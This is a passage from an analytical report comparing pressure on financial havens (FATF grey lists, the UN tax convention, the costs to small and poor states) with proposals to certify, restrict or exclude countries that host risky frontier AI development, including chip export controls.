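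The talks on a UN tax convention produced a full draft text in August 2026. At that session, OECD countries wanted the convention to recognise existing arrangements for exchanging tax information. Kenya objected that many UN members had not helped develop those rules, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), a summary by a sustainable development think tank. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called the session an important procedural gain for the African side but not a substantive breakthrough.

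Negotiators published a revised draft on 16 November, and the sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November, due to run until 10 December (Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). The new draft dropped the definition of illicit financial flows. The African Group, Peru, Belarus and Pakistan asked for it back, according to Tax Justice Network's running log, *UN tax convention* (2025). The definition matters to havens because countries disagree on whether it should include aggressive but possibly legal tax avoidance. If it did, the treaty could treat part of a zero-tax island's lawful business much like laundering.

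In talks on the article on very rich people, the Philippines, Iran and Papua New Guinea stressed national sovereignty over tax. Sierra Leone warned that sovereignty could become a "shield for non-cooperation", and said the article as drafted ensured only "effective discussion about taxation", though the African Group itself appeals to sovereignty when it rejects binding arbitration of tax disputes. Most governments at the talks seem to want to keep their own discretion while imposing firm duties on the places where their money goes.

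More than 145 jurisdictions in the Inclusive Framework agreed to the January 2026 package, according to IBFD, a tax research organisation, and supporters of the existing system can cite this as evidence that it has become much more open. But the United States and the rest of the G7 had already settled the main terms, and countries that wanted a different deal had little to bargain with.

The General Assembly is expected to vote on the convention in September 2027, and a simple majority will be enough. Negotiators seek consensus on the protocols but can decide by majority if they fail, which led some European delegates to ask for the right to opt out of individual provisions. Even an outvoted country has some protection, because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*, from an Italian magazine on ethical finance, reports fears of a "tax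 jungle" in which the South applies one set of rules, the North another, and companies resist rules that could tax them twice.

France could lose the vote at the UN and carry on as before, because most countries in the majority don't have a large enough market to punish it. Nauru, by contrast, had no vote at FATF but had to comply because the members controlled the banks it needed. A vote gives the excluded states more influence over what counts as a fair rule, but not the means to enforce one.

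A UN majority would not necessarily help havens either. Speaking for the African Group in Nairobi, Zambia defended sharing information on trusts, foundations and holding companies, the main products of several havens. Monaco and Liechtenstein would each have one vote among 193. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands sit in the Inclusive Framework in their own right, but they would have no vote at the UN, where only Britain has a seat.

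## What the pressure has cost small and poor states

Most of the governments that pushed for a vote on tax rules at the United Nations have never run a haven, and countries like theirs fill much of FATF's grey list. Without the four October removals, FATF's June 2026 list has 18 names, and only the British Virgin Islands live largely from selling services to foreigners. Lebanon was also a haven, with a 1956 bank-secrecy law, until its banks collapsed in 2019. Kuwait's wealth comes from oil. Most of the others are poor or middle-income countries, and six (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) were on the United Nations' list of least developed countries at the time.

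When a haven loses business under pressure, at least some of it is business that FATF and the OECD wanted to stop. Haiti has hardly any such business, so the pressure harms importers, charities and families with relatives abroad. Falls in capital inflows are the best-studied harm, but countries can also lose bank accounts and aid, and their officials have to spend time complying.

### Fewer correspondent banks

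The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20, and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks, have used SWIFT data to track correspondent banking. Between 2011 and 2018 the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth, although the value of payments rose. The fall was steeper in the Caribbean and parts of the Pacific.

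A one-fifth fall in the number of correspondent banks hardly matters to a country whose banks can choose among 40, but a small bank with only one can be cut off from cross-border payments when that one leaves. In Belize, only two of nine banks still had full correspondent services by 2016, according to the IMF. When Nauru's only bank decided to leave, the country had to bargain for a replacement. In Tonga, money sent home by workers abroad is worth more than a third of GDP, so losing a correspondent would affect most households.

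It is disputed how many of these account closures FATF caused. Suppose a New York bank earns $100,000 a year from a small Caribbean bank's account and spends $90,000 a year on checking it. If FATF grey-lists the country and this adds $15,000 to the cost of the checks, the New York bank would lose money on the account and close it. With the same checking costs, it would keep an account that earned $1 million despite the listing, and it would close one that earned $80,000 even without the listing.

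The best evidence against FATF's lists is the drop in incoming payments that Collin and colleagues and Lagarda and Verastegui found after a listing. But correspondent banks also left countries that FATF had never listed, such as Belize. FATF's regional body for the Caribbean kept Belize on its own list from November 2013 to May 2014, but the big withdrawals came in 2015 and 2016. The banks may have reacted late, but they also had other reasons to leave. HSBC had paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle American charges over laundering and sanctions breaches, and a small Caribbean bank earned its correspondents too little to justify any risk of a similar penalty. Collin and colleagues also found no sign that payments to and from listed countries fell most for the countries usually blamed for de-risking.

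FATF's standards on customer checks also raise the cost of serving every small bank, including those in countries that FATF rates well. This fixed cost may have done more damage than the listings. Studies of the listings cannot detect this effect, because they compare listed countries with unlisted ones that face the same standards.

The EU's own rules add to the confusion. The EU makes its banks run closer checks on countries on its own high-risk list, although the European Commission and several EU governments belong to FATF and joined its consensus that grey-listing does not call for such checks. Мінфін's *FATF виключила Монако та ще три країни із «сірого списку»* (2026), a report from a Ukrainian financial news site, notes that Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco are still on the EU's list. A Congolese importer paying a Belgian supplier may therefore notice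 little change since October. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the report of a summit of banks, public authorities and charities, also attributes de-risking to legal uncertainty.

### Whether listed countries lose aid

The German government's development agency, GIZ, commissioned a study of what a listing does to a country's economy. In *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting*, Morris, Howell and de Koker (2021) compared 173 countries from 2000 to 2019 and wrote that their findings should give "some comfort" to people worried about unintended harm. Their 2023 version covered 177 countries up to 2020 and was more worrying. Aid and World Bank lending seemed to fall while countries were on the list and to stay lower after FATF removed them.

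The pattern behind that summary is uneven. The study splits the two decades into four periods because FATF changed the wording and number of its lists several times.

| Period | Aid and World Bank lending around a listing |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Aid rose after removal |
| 2007–2009 | World Bank lending fell, but FATF named only a handful of countries |
| 2010–2015 | Aid and World Bank lending fell while countries carried out reforms and after removal |
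| 2016–2020 | Aid fell at listing, rose while countries carried out reforms, and fell again after removal |

The most recent period is the best guide to today's grey list, and aid was higher in that period while governments were working through their action plans. Some donors may have paid for the reforms. If so, a country could receive more aid in total and still have less for clinics and roads, and it would lose the extra money once it left the list. The study could not test this because it used total aid and did not separate out money for financial supervision.

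The researchers call their results correlations. A coup or a corruption scandal could lead both FATF and aid donors to lose confidence in a country. A growing economy could also explain some of the fall after removal, since countries that become richer qualify for fewer cheap loans. Officials may also be too busy with FATF's demands to negotiate loans.

The study's method raises further doubts. The model controls for the financial crisis years of 2007 and 2008 but not for each of the other years, so a worldwide cut in aid budgets could look like an effect of listing. The researchers also interpolated some missing data. They tested twelve combinations of period and listing stage against many indicators, sometimes with delays of one or two years, and highlighted results down to the 80 per cent confidence level. At that level, when there is no real effect, about one in five tests would still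 appear to show one. The results for aid in the last two periods are stronger than that, but the study is still more useful as a reason for donors to check what they do after a listing than as an estimate of how much aid countries lose.

### The work of complying

FATF's 40 Recommendations apply to a country of 100,000 people as well as to one of 60 million. Both need a financial intelligence unit, supervisors for banks and estate agents, a register of company owners, and prosecutors who can trace money. If the small country needs 25 officials for this and its civil service has 2,500, the work takes 1 per cent of its staff, and those 25 are likely to be among its best lawyers and accountants. The large country has 600 times as many people and needs more officials, but far fewer than 600 times as many.

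This difficulty helps explain why 84 per cent of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries got low marks. The figure is a weaker guide to how much dirty money they handle, because a country with few banks and little foreign business can score badly on almost everything without mattering much to launderers elsewhere.

FATF has accepted part of this criticism. In 2024 it gave the least developed countries lower priority for review, and NGM's *About the FATF*, an Australian firm's summary of FATF's annual report for 2024–25, describes the start of a project to find out what low-capacity countries need. The project ended in October 2026, when FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments. According to The Tribune, these should let countries begin with the reforms that do the most good, given their risks. A country where officials steal from the treasury could start with corruption cases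 and leave the supervision of gem dealers until later.

The Tribune also reports that FATF kept the standards unchanged. That decision is defensible because if poor countries had to meet a lower standard, foreign banks might trust them even less, and launderers would know which countries to use. But the October announcement did not explain whether a tailored assessment would change the marks that lead to a referral. If it changes only the order of the work, a country with low marks on six outcomes will still go to the review group, though it may have a more sensible list of things to do.

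The aid study had gone further, recommending that FATF estimate the likely economic harm before it lists a country and plan development aid to offset it. The study also noted that many countries improve during the observation year and so pose less risk when FATF lists them than when it evaluated them. Banks that start checking more closely on the day of the listing are therefore reacting late. Tailored assessments do not address how banks and donors respond to a listing.

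They also do not give poor countries a vote. Countries outside FATF normally attend through their regional bodies, but in October FATF invited Barbados, Namibia and Thailand to take part as individual countries for the first time. Guests can explain their problems to members at a plenary but, unlike members, cannot block a consensus.

The legal scholar Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri argues that pressure of this kind tends to produce superficial compliance, in which emerging economies pass the laws that outsiders want without really applying them. FATF's ratings are at least consistent with this. Its annual report puts technical compliance, the quality of laws on paper, above 75 per cent in all major areas of its work, while effectiveness in the poorest countries is mostly low. However, the compliance figure covers many more countries than the effectiveness finding, and training investigators takes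 years, much longer than passing a law. A gap between law and practice may therefore reflect a lack of staff rather than a government's unwillingness to enforce the law.

### Charities and remittances

A law passed to satisfy FATF can do harm if a government uses it for another purpose. Under Recommendation 8, countries should protect non-profit organisations from terrorists who might use them to raise or move money. Until 2016 it described such organisations as "particularly vulnerable", and governments that wanted to restrict their critics could cite it when they limited foreign donations or made charities register with the police. FATF narrowed the wording in 2016 and again in 2023, so that countries should act only where they have found a real risk.

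Sri Lanka shows that the problem has continued since FATF changed its wording. Daily FT's *UN warns Sri Lanka risks failing FATF test with blanket curbs* (2026) reports a speech that Marc-André Franche, the senior UN official in Sri Lanka, gave while FATF's regional body was evaluating the country. He warned that blanket restrictions on civil society would undermine the security and development goals that the rules are meant to serve. A government can thus blame FATF for restrictions that would lower its FATF rating.

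FATF has also tried to protect aid in places where armed groups are under sanctions. In June 2026 it updated Recommendation 6, on freezing terrorists' assets, to reflect two UN Security Council resolutions that exempt humanitarian assistance and basic needs. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026) advises firms to check that their sanctions procedures allow for these exemptions. In October FATF added that closer checks on Myanmar should not disrupt aid, charities or remittances, as National Law Review notes.

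Such exemptions permit a bank to make a payment but do not oblige it to. If a London bank processes a charity's transfer to Yemen, it earns a small fee and takes a small risk of a very large fine. If it delays the transfer for a month, it loses almost nothing, but the delay hurts the charity and the people waiting for food or medicine.

Banks make the same calculation about remittance firms. In 2013 Barclays told Dahabshiil, the largest money-transfer company serving Somalia, that it would close its account. A London court ordered the bank to keep the account open temporarily, and the two sides later settled. Somalia was on neither of FATF's lists, so Barclays was reacting to the general risk of fines, not to a listing.

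When a remittance firm loses its bank, it usually has to send money by a slower or more expensive route. Suppose a nurse sends her parents $200 a month, and the fee rises from 5 to 9 per cent. The family loses another $8 a month, or nearly $100 a year. If the country receives $300 million a year in remittances, the higher fee costs its households $12 million a year. This loss would barely show in the GDP figures that economists use to measure the effects of listing, but it would fall mostly on people who have very little.

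### What the countries got in return

The clearest financial gains have gone to rich havens, such as Bermuda with its new corporate tax. Poor countries have much less to collect from a top-up tax. Many already have corporate tax rates of 25 or 30 per cent, so a multinational there owes the top-up only if the government has given it generous exemptions. Automatic exchange of bank data has also helped them less, because before a country can receive the data it must build systems to keep them secure and to collect the same data from its own banks. Many of the poorest have not yet done so, even though their wealthy citizens keep money abroad.

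Poor countries have gained more in the quality of their institutions. NGM's summary reports that 11 grey-listed countries notably improved their investigations and prosecutions of money laundering in 2024–25, and that 15 improved supervision. The Democratic Republic of the Congo left the list in October 2026 better able to identify and investigate terrorist financing, according to FATF's president. These are FATF's judgements of its own programme. Still, honest bank supervisors and working financial police are likely to help a country with much more than money laundering.

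Some governments wanted these reforms anyway. Morris and colleagues observe that governments have cited the economic threat of a listing to weaken domestic opposition to new anti-money-laundering laws. A finance minister who wants to regulate powerful casino owners can tell parliament that the country will otherwise lose its foreign banks, and this threat is useful even if the loss would be small.

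The evidence that the pressure has made banks cleaner is mixed. In some periods, the share of loans not being repaid fell around a listing or during reforms. Between 2016 and 2020, it fell at the listing but rose again while countries carried out their plans. Bad loans are also a poor measure of dirty money, because criminals may repay their loans on time.

FATF (2025) describes the recovery of criminal assets as low around the world, though it ought to be the most direct benefit for poor countries, whose corrupt officials often hide what they steal in richer ones. GCFFC puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while recorded confiscations are small and nobody has measured how much crime is prevented. Prevention could be worth far more than confiscation, but a government in Haiti or Nepal has no estimate of that benefit to compare with what it spends.

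Large sums usually come back because the places that held the money acted. In 2020 Jersey and the United States returned more than $300 million that Nigeria's former dictator Sani Abacha had stolen and moved abroad. FATF grey-listed Nigeria three years later.

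## Proposals to certify or exclude countries over AI safety

Large countries started pressing financial havens decades after the havens began operating. Some AI researchers want governments to agree, before any country comes to rely on income from AI work that others forbid, on what pressure they would apply.

### Whether developers will move

Strict rules in one country could send AI developers to another, as Nussbaum predicted. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns of a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules because they think this will give their own firms an advantage.

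The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its researchers describe several ways one country outside an agreement could undermine it. The country could attract some of the few people able to advance the technology. Companies in member countries could send forbidden research there. Less careful firms there could undercut firms in member countries, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement.

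There is little evidence that AI companies have moved to escape safety rules. MIRI names none that has, and Trager and colleagues write about what could happen. They reproduce a count of 36 significant machine-learning systems from 2022, of which 16 came from the United States, eight from Britain, three from China and one from Singapore. No Caribbean or Pacific haven appears. The count doesn't settle the question, because hardly any country in 2022 had strict rules for a developer to escape.

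An AI developer is also harder to move than a deposit. Money can be sent from Zurich to Singapore in a day, but a developer needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and staff willing to relocate. The developer might not have to move everything, though. It could keep its headquarters in California and run the forbidden project in a laboratory abroad, much as bankers in London make deals and record them in a haven.

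### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization. They borrow from FATF and from the United Nations agencies that oversee aviation and shipping. The plan has four parts:

1. The organisation works with national regulators to write minimum standards for AI.
2. It certifies countries that have put the standards into law and can enforce them. It would probably also judge results, as FATF does with its 11 outcomes.
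3. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones.
4. They can also refuse to sell uncertified countries specialised chips and other things needed to build AI.

The organisation would certify countries, and each country would police its own companies. As an example of what the standards could require, Trager and colleagues suggest three kinds of licence:

- **Models:** a developer needs a licence for any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps that a computer performs. It has to describe the project in advance and have the risks evaluated.
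- **Developers:** a company that trains such models has to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres:** a centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips has to account for them and refuse service to unlicensed companies.

Suppose a developer trains a model on an uncertified island, and a South Korean company builds the model into its accounting software. France would refuse the software even if South Korea had a certificate, because the ban covers the whole supply chain. The company would therefore have a reason to avoid the island's model, and the island would lose customers outside France too.

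Enforcing this would be difficult because a customs officer can inspect a ship but cannot easily tell which model wrote part of a program. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and point to techniques for marking digital files and tracing their origin.

The plan would be harsher than FATF's lists in one respect, because it would exclude unreviewed countries until they qualify. FATF names countries that fail, so a country that nobody has reviewed keeps its normal access to banks. FATF never managed to create a "white list" of this kind, but aviation has something close to one. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can ban the airlines of those that don't.

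Having to start outside the system would be hardest on countries with few officials. Trager and colleagues answer that the organisation could inspect companies for any government that asked. A country with two data centres could then join without building its own technical agency, though its own courts would still have to punish violations. Small states would avoid much of the kind of fixed cost that FATF's rules impose on them. The complaint about who writes the rules would remain, although the plan reserves board seats for countries without advanced AI industries.

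As evidence that such schemes work, Trager and colleagues note that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's Recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. The rise mostly shows that countries passed the laws FATF wanted. Better laws need not change what companies do, as with company-formation agents, so an AI certificate based on laws alone would be little evidence of how companies behave.

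### How enforcement becomes the default

Agreements to punish an outsider tend to suffer from free-riding. Suppose ten countries agree to ban a cheap AI service from an uncertified island. Each ban costs the country's firms $10 million a year and gives each of the ten countries a safety benefit worth $3 million. If all ten keep the ban, each gains $30 million and loses $10 million, for a net gain of $20 million. A country that quietly drops its ban still gains $27 million from the other nine and loses nothing, so every country is tempted to drop it.

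Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, after some notice. A country that dropped its ban would lose its certificate and therefore its AI trade with the other nine. If that trade were worth $500 million a year, no government would give it up to gain $7 million. The members could stop enforcing only by agreeing to change the rules, so the need to act together would now help enforcement.

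This argument is convincing for small and middle-sized members but weaker for a very large one, because the other members have to carry out the punishment. If the United States dropped its ban, the other nine would have to stop buying American AI, which would hurt them far more than the island's service did. They would probably look for a way to exempt the United States instead, as the Inclusive Framework did when Washington objected to the minimum tax.

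Trager and colleagues concede part of this. They expect the strict version to need more political will at the start than a version that only asks members to adopt the bans. They also say that if a few key markets left, others might follow until the strict version turned into the weaker one or collapsed.

They are optimistic for two reasons. Shipping rules already require governments to write some enforcement into their own laws, and this has worked well. They also cite research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. That finding is hard to interpret, because governments may accept strict enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

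### Whether trade law allows the bans

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not normally discriminate between one another's goods. Trager and colleagues argue that the bans would fit the exceptions for protecting life, health and essential security. They also note that the rules on technical standards favour measures based on an international standard, which the new organisation would supply. They assume that trade law covers AI, though this is debatable because no trade agreement deals with AI specifically.

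A WTO panel might still ask whether a ban was necessary. It would consider how important the aim was, how much the ban contributed to it, how far the ban restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that preventing AI disasters is clearly important and that the bans would probably pass if they reduced the risk. That is a demanding condition, because import bans would do little if the software could not be traced.

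The exceptions also forbid arbitrary discrimination, which could be a problem for a scheme that certifies whole countries. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges objected to an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles, partly because it shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets in an uncertified country's waters. A careful AI developer on an uncertified island could make the same complaint. The United States later relaxed its scheme, partly by accepting foreign programmes that worked as well as its own, and the judges approved it in 2001. An AI scheme could probably survive a challenge if certification depended on results and careful developers had a way to prove themselves.

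### The great powers' diverging interests

Trager and colleagues call the organisation's governance a difficult issue because the most powerful countries want different things from it. The nuclear powers all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so they can more easily support international inspections. The leading AI countries, however, are competing with each other. China might use an inspection to learn how American companies train their models, and the United States might do the same to China.

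The plan would limit the spread of technical detail by leaving inspections to national regulators, so American officials would inspect American companies and pass on as little as possible. The organisation would still need technical knowledge to write good standards. If a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the organisation should lower its threshold, but the company's government might not want to reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings like those that national intelligence services give the International Atomic Energy Agency, but accept that these would not fully solve the problem.

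If governments inspected their own companies, the countries with the most dangerous AI would have the most control over the evidence against them. They might also have reserved seats on the board, as the most advanced nuclear countries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under FATF's rules, by contrast, foreign experts evaluate even the United States.

The plan also leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues expect will be harder to control and take longer. A government that wanted to shelter a dangerous project could therefore put it under its armed forces.

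### An agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, wherever someone builds it. A single country outside the agreement could therefore endanger everyone despite the members' sacrifices, whereas the last holdout among the five financial havens in the earlier example could cost the large countries tax revenue.

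The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would have to decide by consensus. Either country could veto the technical staff's decisions.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The two limits support each other because 16 H100s need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP, so a developer hiding that many from inspectors would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

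The draft also restricts research, because better methods make the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ run with 10²², which needs no approval. An AI haven with few chips could therefore be dangerous if it attracted enough good researchers.

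Members would put pressure on countries outside the agreement in several ways:

- **Chips:** members would not sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would check that nobody rented members' chips remotely for forbidden work.
- **Trade and travel:** members could ban their AI services and impose sanctions and visa bans.
- **People:** citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere, and would risk arrest even if they moved abroad.
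- **Force:** if a country made credible progress towards superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

The chip ban relies on the industry being concentrated in a few firms. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outsider could realistically produce competitive chips. Chips that outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

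MIRI also proposes benefits for joining: access to the members' supervised computing power, technical help for poorer countries and shared costs. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive, because small countries are the most likely to find the cost too high. A country that left would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards.

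These terms go far beyond anything FATF or the OECD has asked for, because members could use force against a country that had never signed the agreement. Scher and colleagues say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify global enforcement. Readers who accept that risk will think it justifies sabotaging a data centre, while those who think the risk is tiny will see the agreement as a licence for two powers to attack weaker countries.

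MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that seek dangerous technology. These examples are not entirely reassuring, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but an agreement on superintelligence would have to prevent every failure.

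Scher and colleagues think that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that the political will does not yet exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder treaty that would let development above a compute threshold continue, subject to audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and carry out the most sensitive tests. If they judged the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to pause the project.

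Scholefield and colleagues would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used, an idea that comes from banking. They also want governments to require reports of harm caused by AI, partly because they expect voters to support a treaty only after seeing concrete damage.

The list of provisions sets no terms for countries outside the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues say the United States and China would have to join. They consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising ways to persuade other countries to join, but they don't specify either. An island that stayed out could therefore host a project that members had paused, unless its chip suppliers refused to sell to it.

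| | Certification plan | Superintelligence agreement | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Licences for advanced models | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Pause if auditors find an unacceptable risk |
| Who decides | A new organisation | The United States and China at first | National AI safety institutes |
| Military AI | Excluded | Included | Ideally included |
| Countries outside | Import ban, perhaps a chip ban | Chip ban, trade penalties, possibly force | No terms |
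| Reasons to join | Access to markets, help with inspections | Supervised computing, technical help, shared costs | None specified |

### What the law requires in late 2026

No government has adopted any of these plans. The strongest binding rules are the European Union's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information, test a model, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, so a company that moved to a haven would still have to follow them unless it gave up its EU customers.

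Some US states have their own AI safety laws. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty, and the accord does not bind other countries.

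Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no technical limits that an inspector could check.

Governments and researchers disagree about which models need checking. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to start regulating at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore be presumed a systemic risk in the EU but fall below California's threshold.

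Agreeing on a number would not settle what makes a model safe enough. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer hard biology questions and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. An inspector would therefore have no reliable way to tell whether a country was letting dangerous models through.

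Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the structure of the new organisation within six months of a summit and set the standards later. They pointed out that 52 governments negotiated the aviation convention in about a month in 1944. The standards could take much longer. FATF issued its first Recommendations in 1990 but did not publish a list of countries until 2000.

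## Which financial tools could restrain an AI haven

Developers are already moving some computing abroad, though not to escape safety rules. American voters and local governments have begun to restrict new data centres, partly because of the electricity and water they use. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysian data centres the day after Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. One consultant he quotes expects the centres that train models to move abroad more readily than those that answer users' requests, which have to stay near users. Training is also the stage that most safety proposals aim to control. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers may move to places with fewer rules, but names no developer that has done so.

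The United States has started to pressure the hosts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, restricts chip sales to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Its purpose is national security, not AI safety, but it uses several methods that governments first used on banks.

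Four tools from finance might work on an AI haven: public lists, pressure through suppliers, reports to the home country, and home-country rules that apply to a company's operations abroad. No government has yet used any of them against a host of dangerous AI work, so the judgments below are inferences from the financial record. They concern two hypothetical hosts, called the island and the great power. The island is a small state that rents two data centres, with 5,000 advanced chips, to a laboratory from a large country. The great power trains its own models with its own money and researchers, and has its own armed forces.

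| Tool | Why it worked in finance | Effect on the island | Effect on the great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list | Banks pulled back, or governments feared they would | Weak unless suppliers must act on it | Almost none |
| Pressure through suppliers | Havens needed accounts at large foreign banks | Strong before the chips arrive, weaker afterwards | Strong only while it needs foreign chips |
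| Reports to the home country | The home tax office could act on the data | Useful if the home country has safety rules | None, because home and host are the same |
| Home-country rule that follows the firm | The haven did not have to agree | Strong if the home country applies it | None, for the same reason |

### A public list of lax countries

A FATF listing has an effect partly because banks already have to judge how risky their customers' countries are. An AI list would start without users who have a similar duty. A company in Lyon that buys accounting software, for example, rarely knows where the model inside it was trained.

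In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, Shankar recommends FATF as a template for the G7's work on advanced AI but concedes that listing countries does not carry over easily. He suggests that governments might instead limit access to advanced AI, or to the cloud services behind it, in countries where they consider its use risky. The G7 would first have to agree on AI policy and data protection. A list backed by such limits would be enforced through government orders rather than by markets.

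The American rule on chip exports already uses a binding list. It names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher-than-normal risk that chips will end up with buyers the United States wants to exclude, and sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips there.

If an international body listed the island but no government restricted its supplies, the laboratory would probably keep paying rent. The list might even attract customers to the island by showing other developers where the rules were lax. After the 2009 tax treaties, one wealth manager steered his client towards havens that had not signed.

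The great power would probably never appear on the list, because it could block its own listing if the body worked by consensus, as FATF does. The most likely failure is therefore a list that names countries with few inspectors and little AI but leaves out the most advanced projects.

### Chips and cloud services in place of banks

Pressure through banks worked because havens needed accounts in New York every day, and only a few large banks could provide them. AI developers depend on even fewer suppliers of advanced chips.

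The American rule uses this dependence. The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

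A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo.

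The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the checks, which resemble a bank's search for a beneficial owner. The seller should keep records of how the data centre identifies its clients and who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. The duty continues after delivery. If the island's operator bought its chips to serve a Brazilian bank and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, it would need a licence for the change.

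This rule would restrain the island if its tenant were Chinese, but not if the tenant were an American laboratory avoiding safety rules at home. Even in the five named countries, buyers headquartered in the United States need no licence as long as the department receives the required monthly reports. Washington could use the same licensing system for safety, for example by granting licences only for data centres that admit inspectors.

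The limit of 750 chips also still allows large training runs. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would take about two weeks to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which their draft treaty would ban training. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four years, so the rule does block the largest projects.

A client might also rent 700 chips from each of several operators, just as money launderers split deposits to stay under a reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls on AI chips, credits this comparison to the researcher Lennart Heim and colleagues. The American rule counts linked data centres together if they share computing or workloads. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to consider commenting on how this counting will work.

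A New York bank can close a haven's account at any time, but Nvidia can only refuse to sell the island more chips, and the 5,000 chips already there would keep working. Engineers could build in a way to switch chips off remotely, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that importing countries will resist giving the few chip-producing states that much control.

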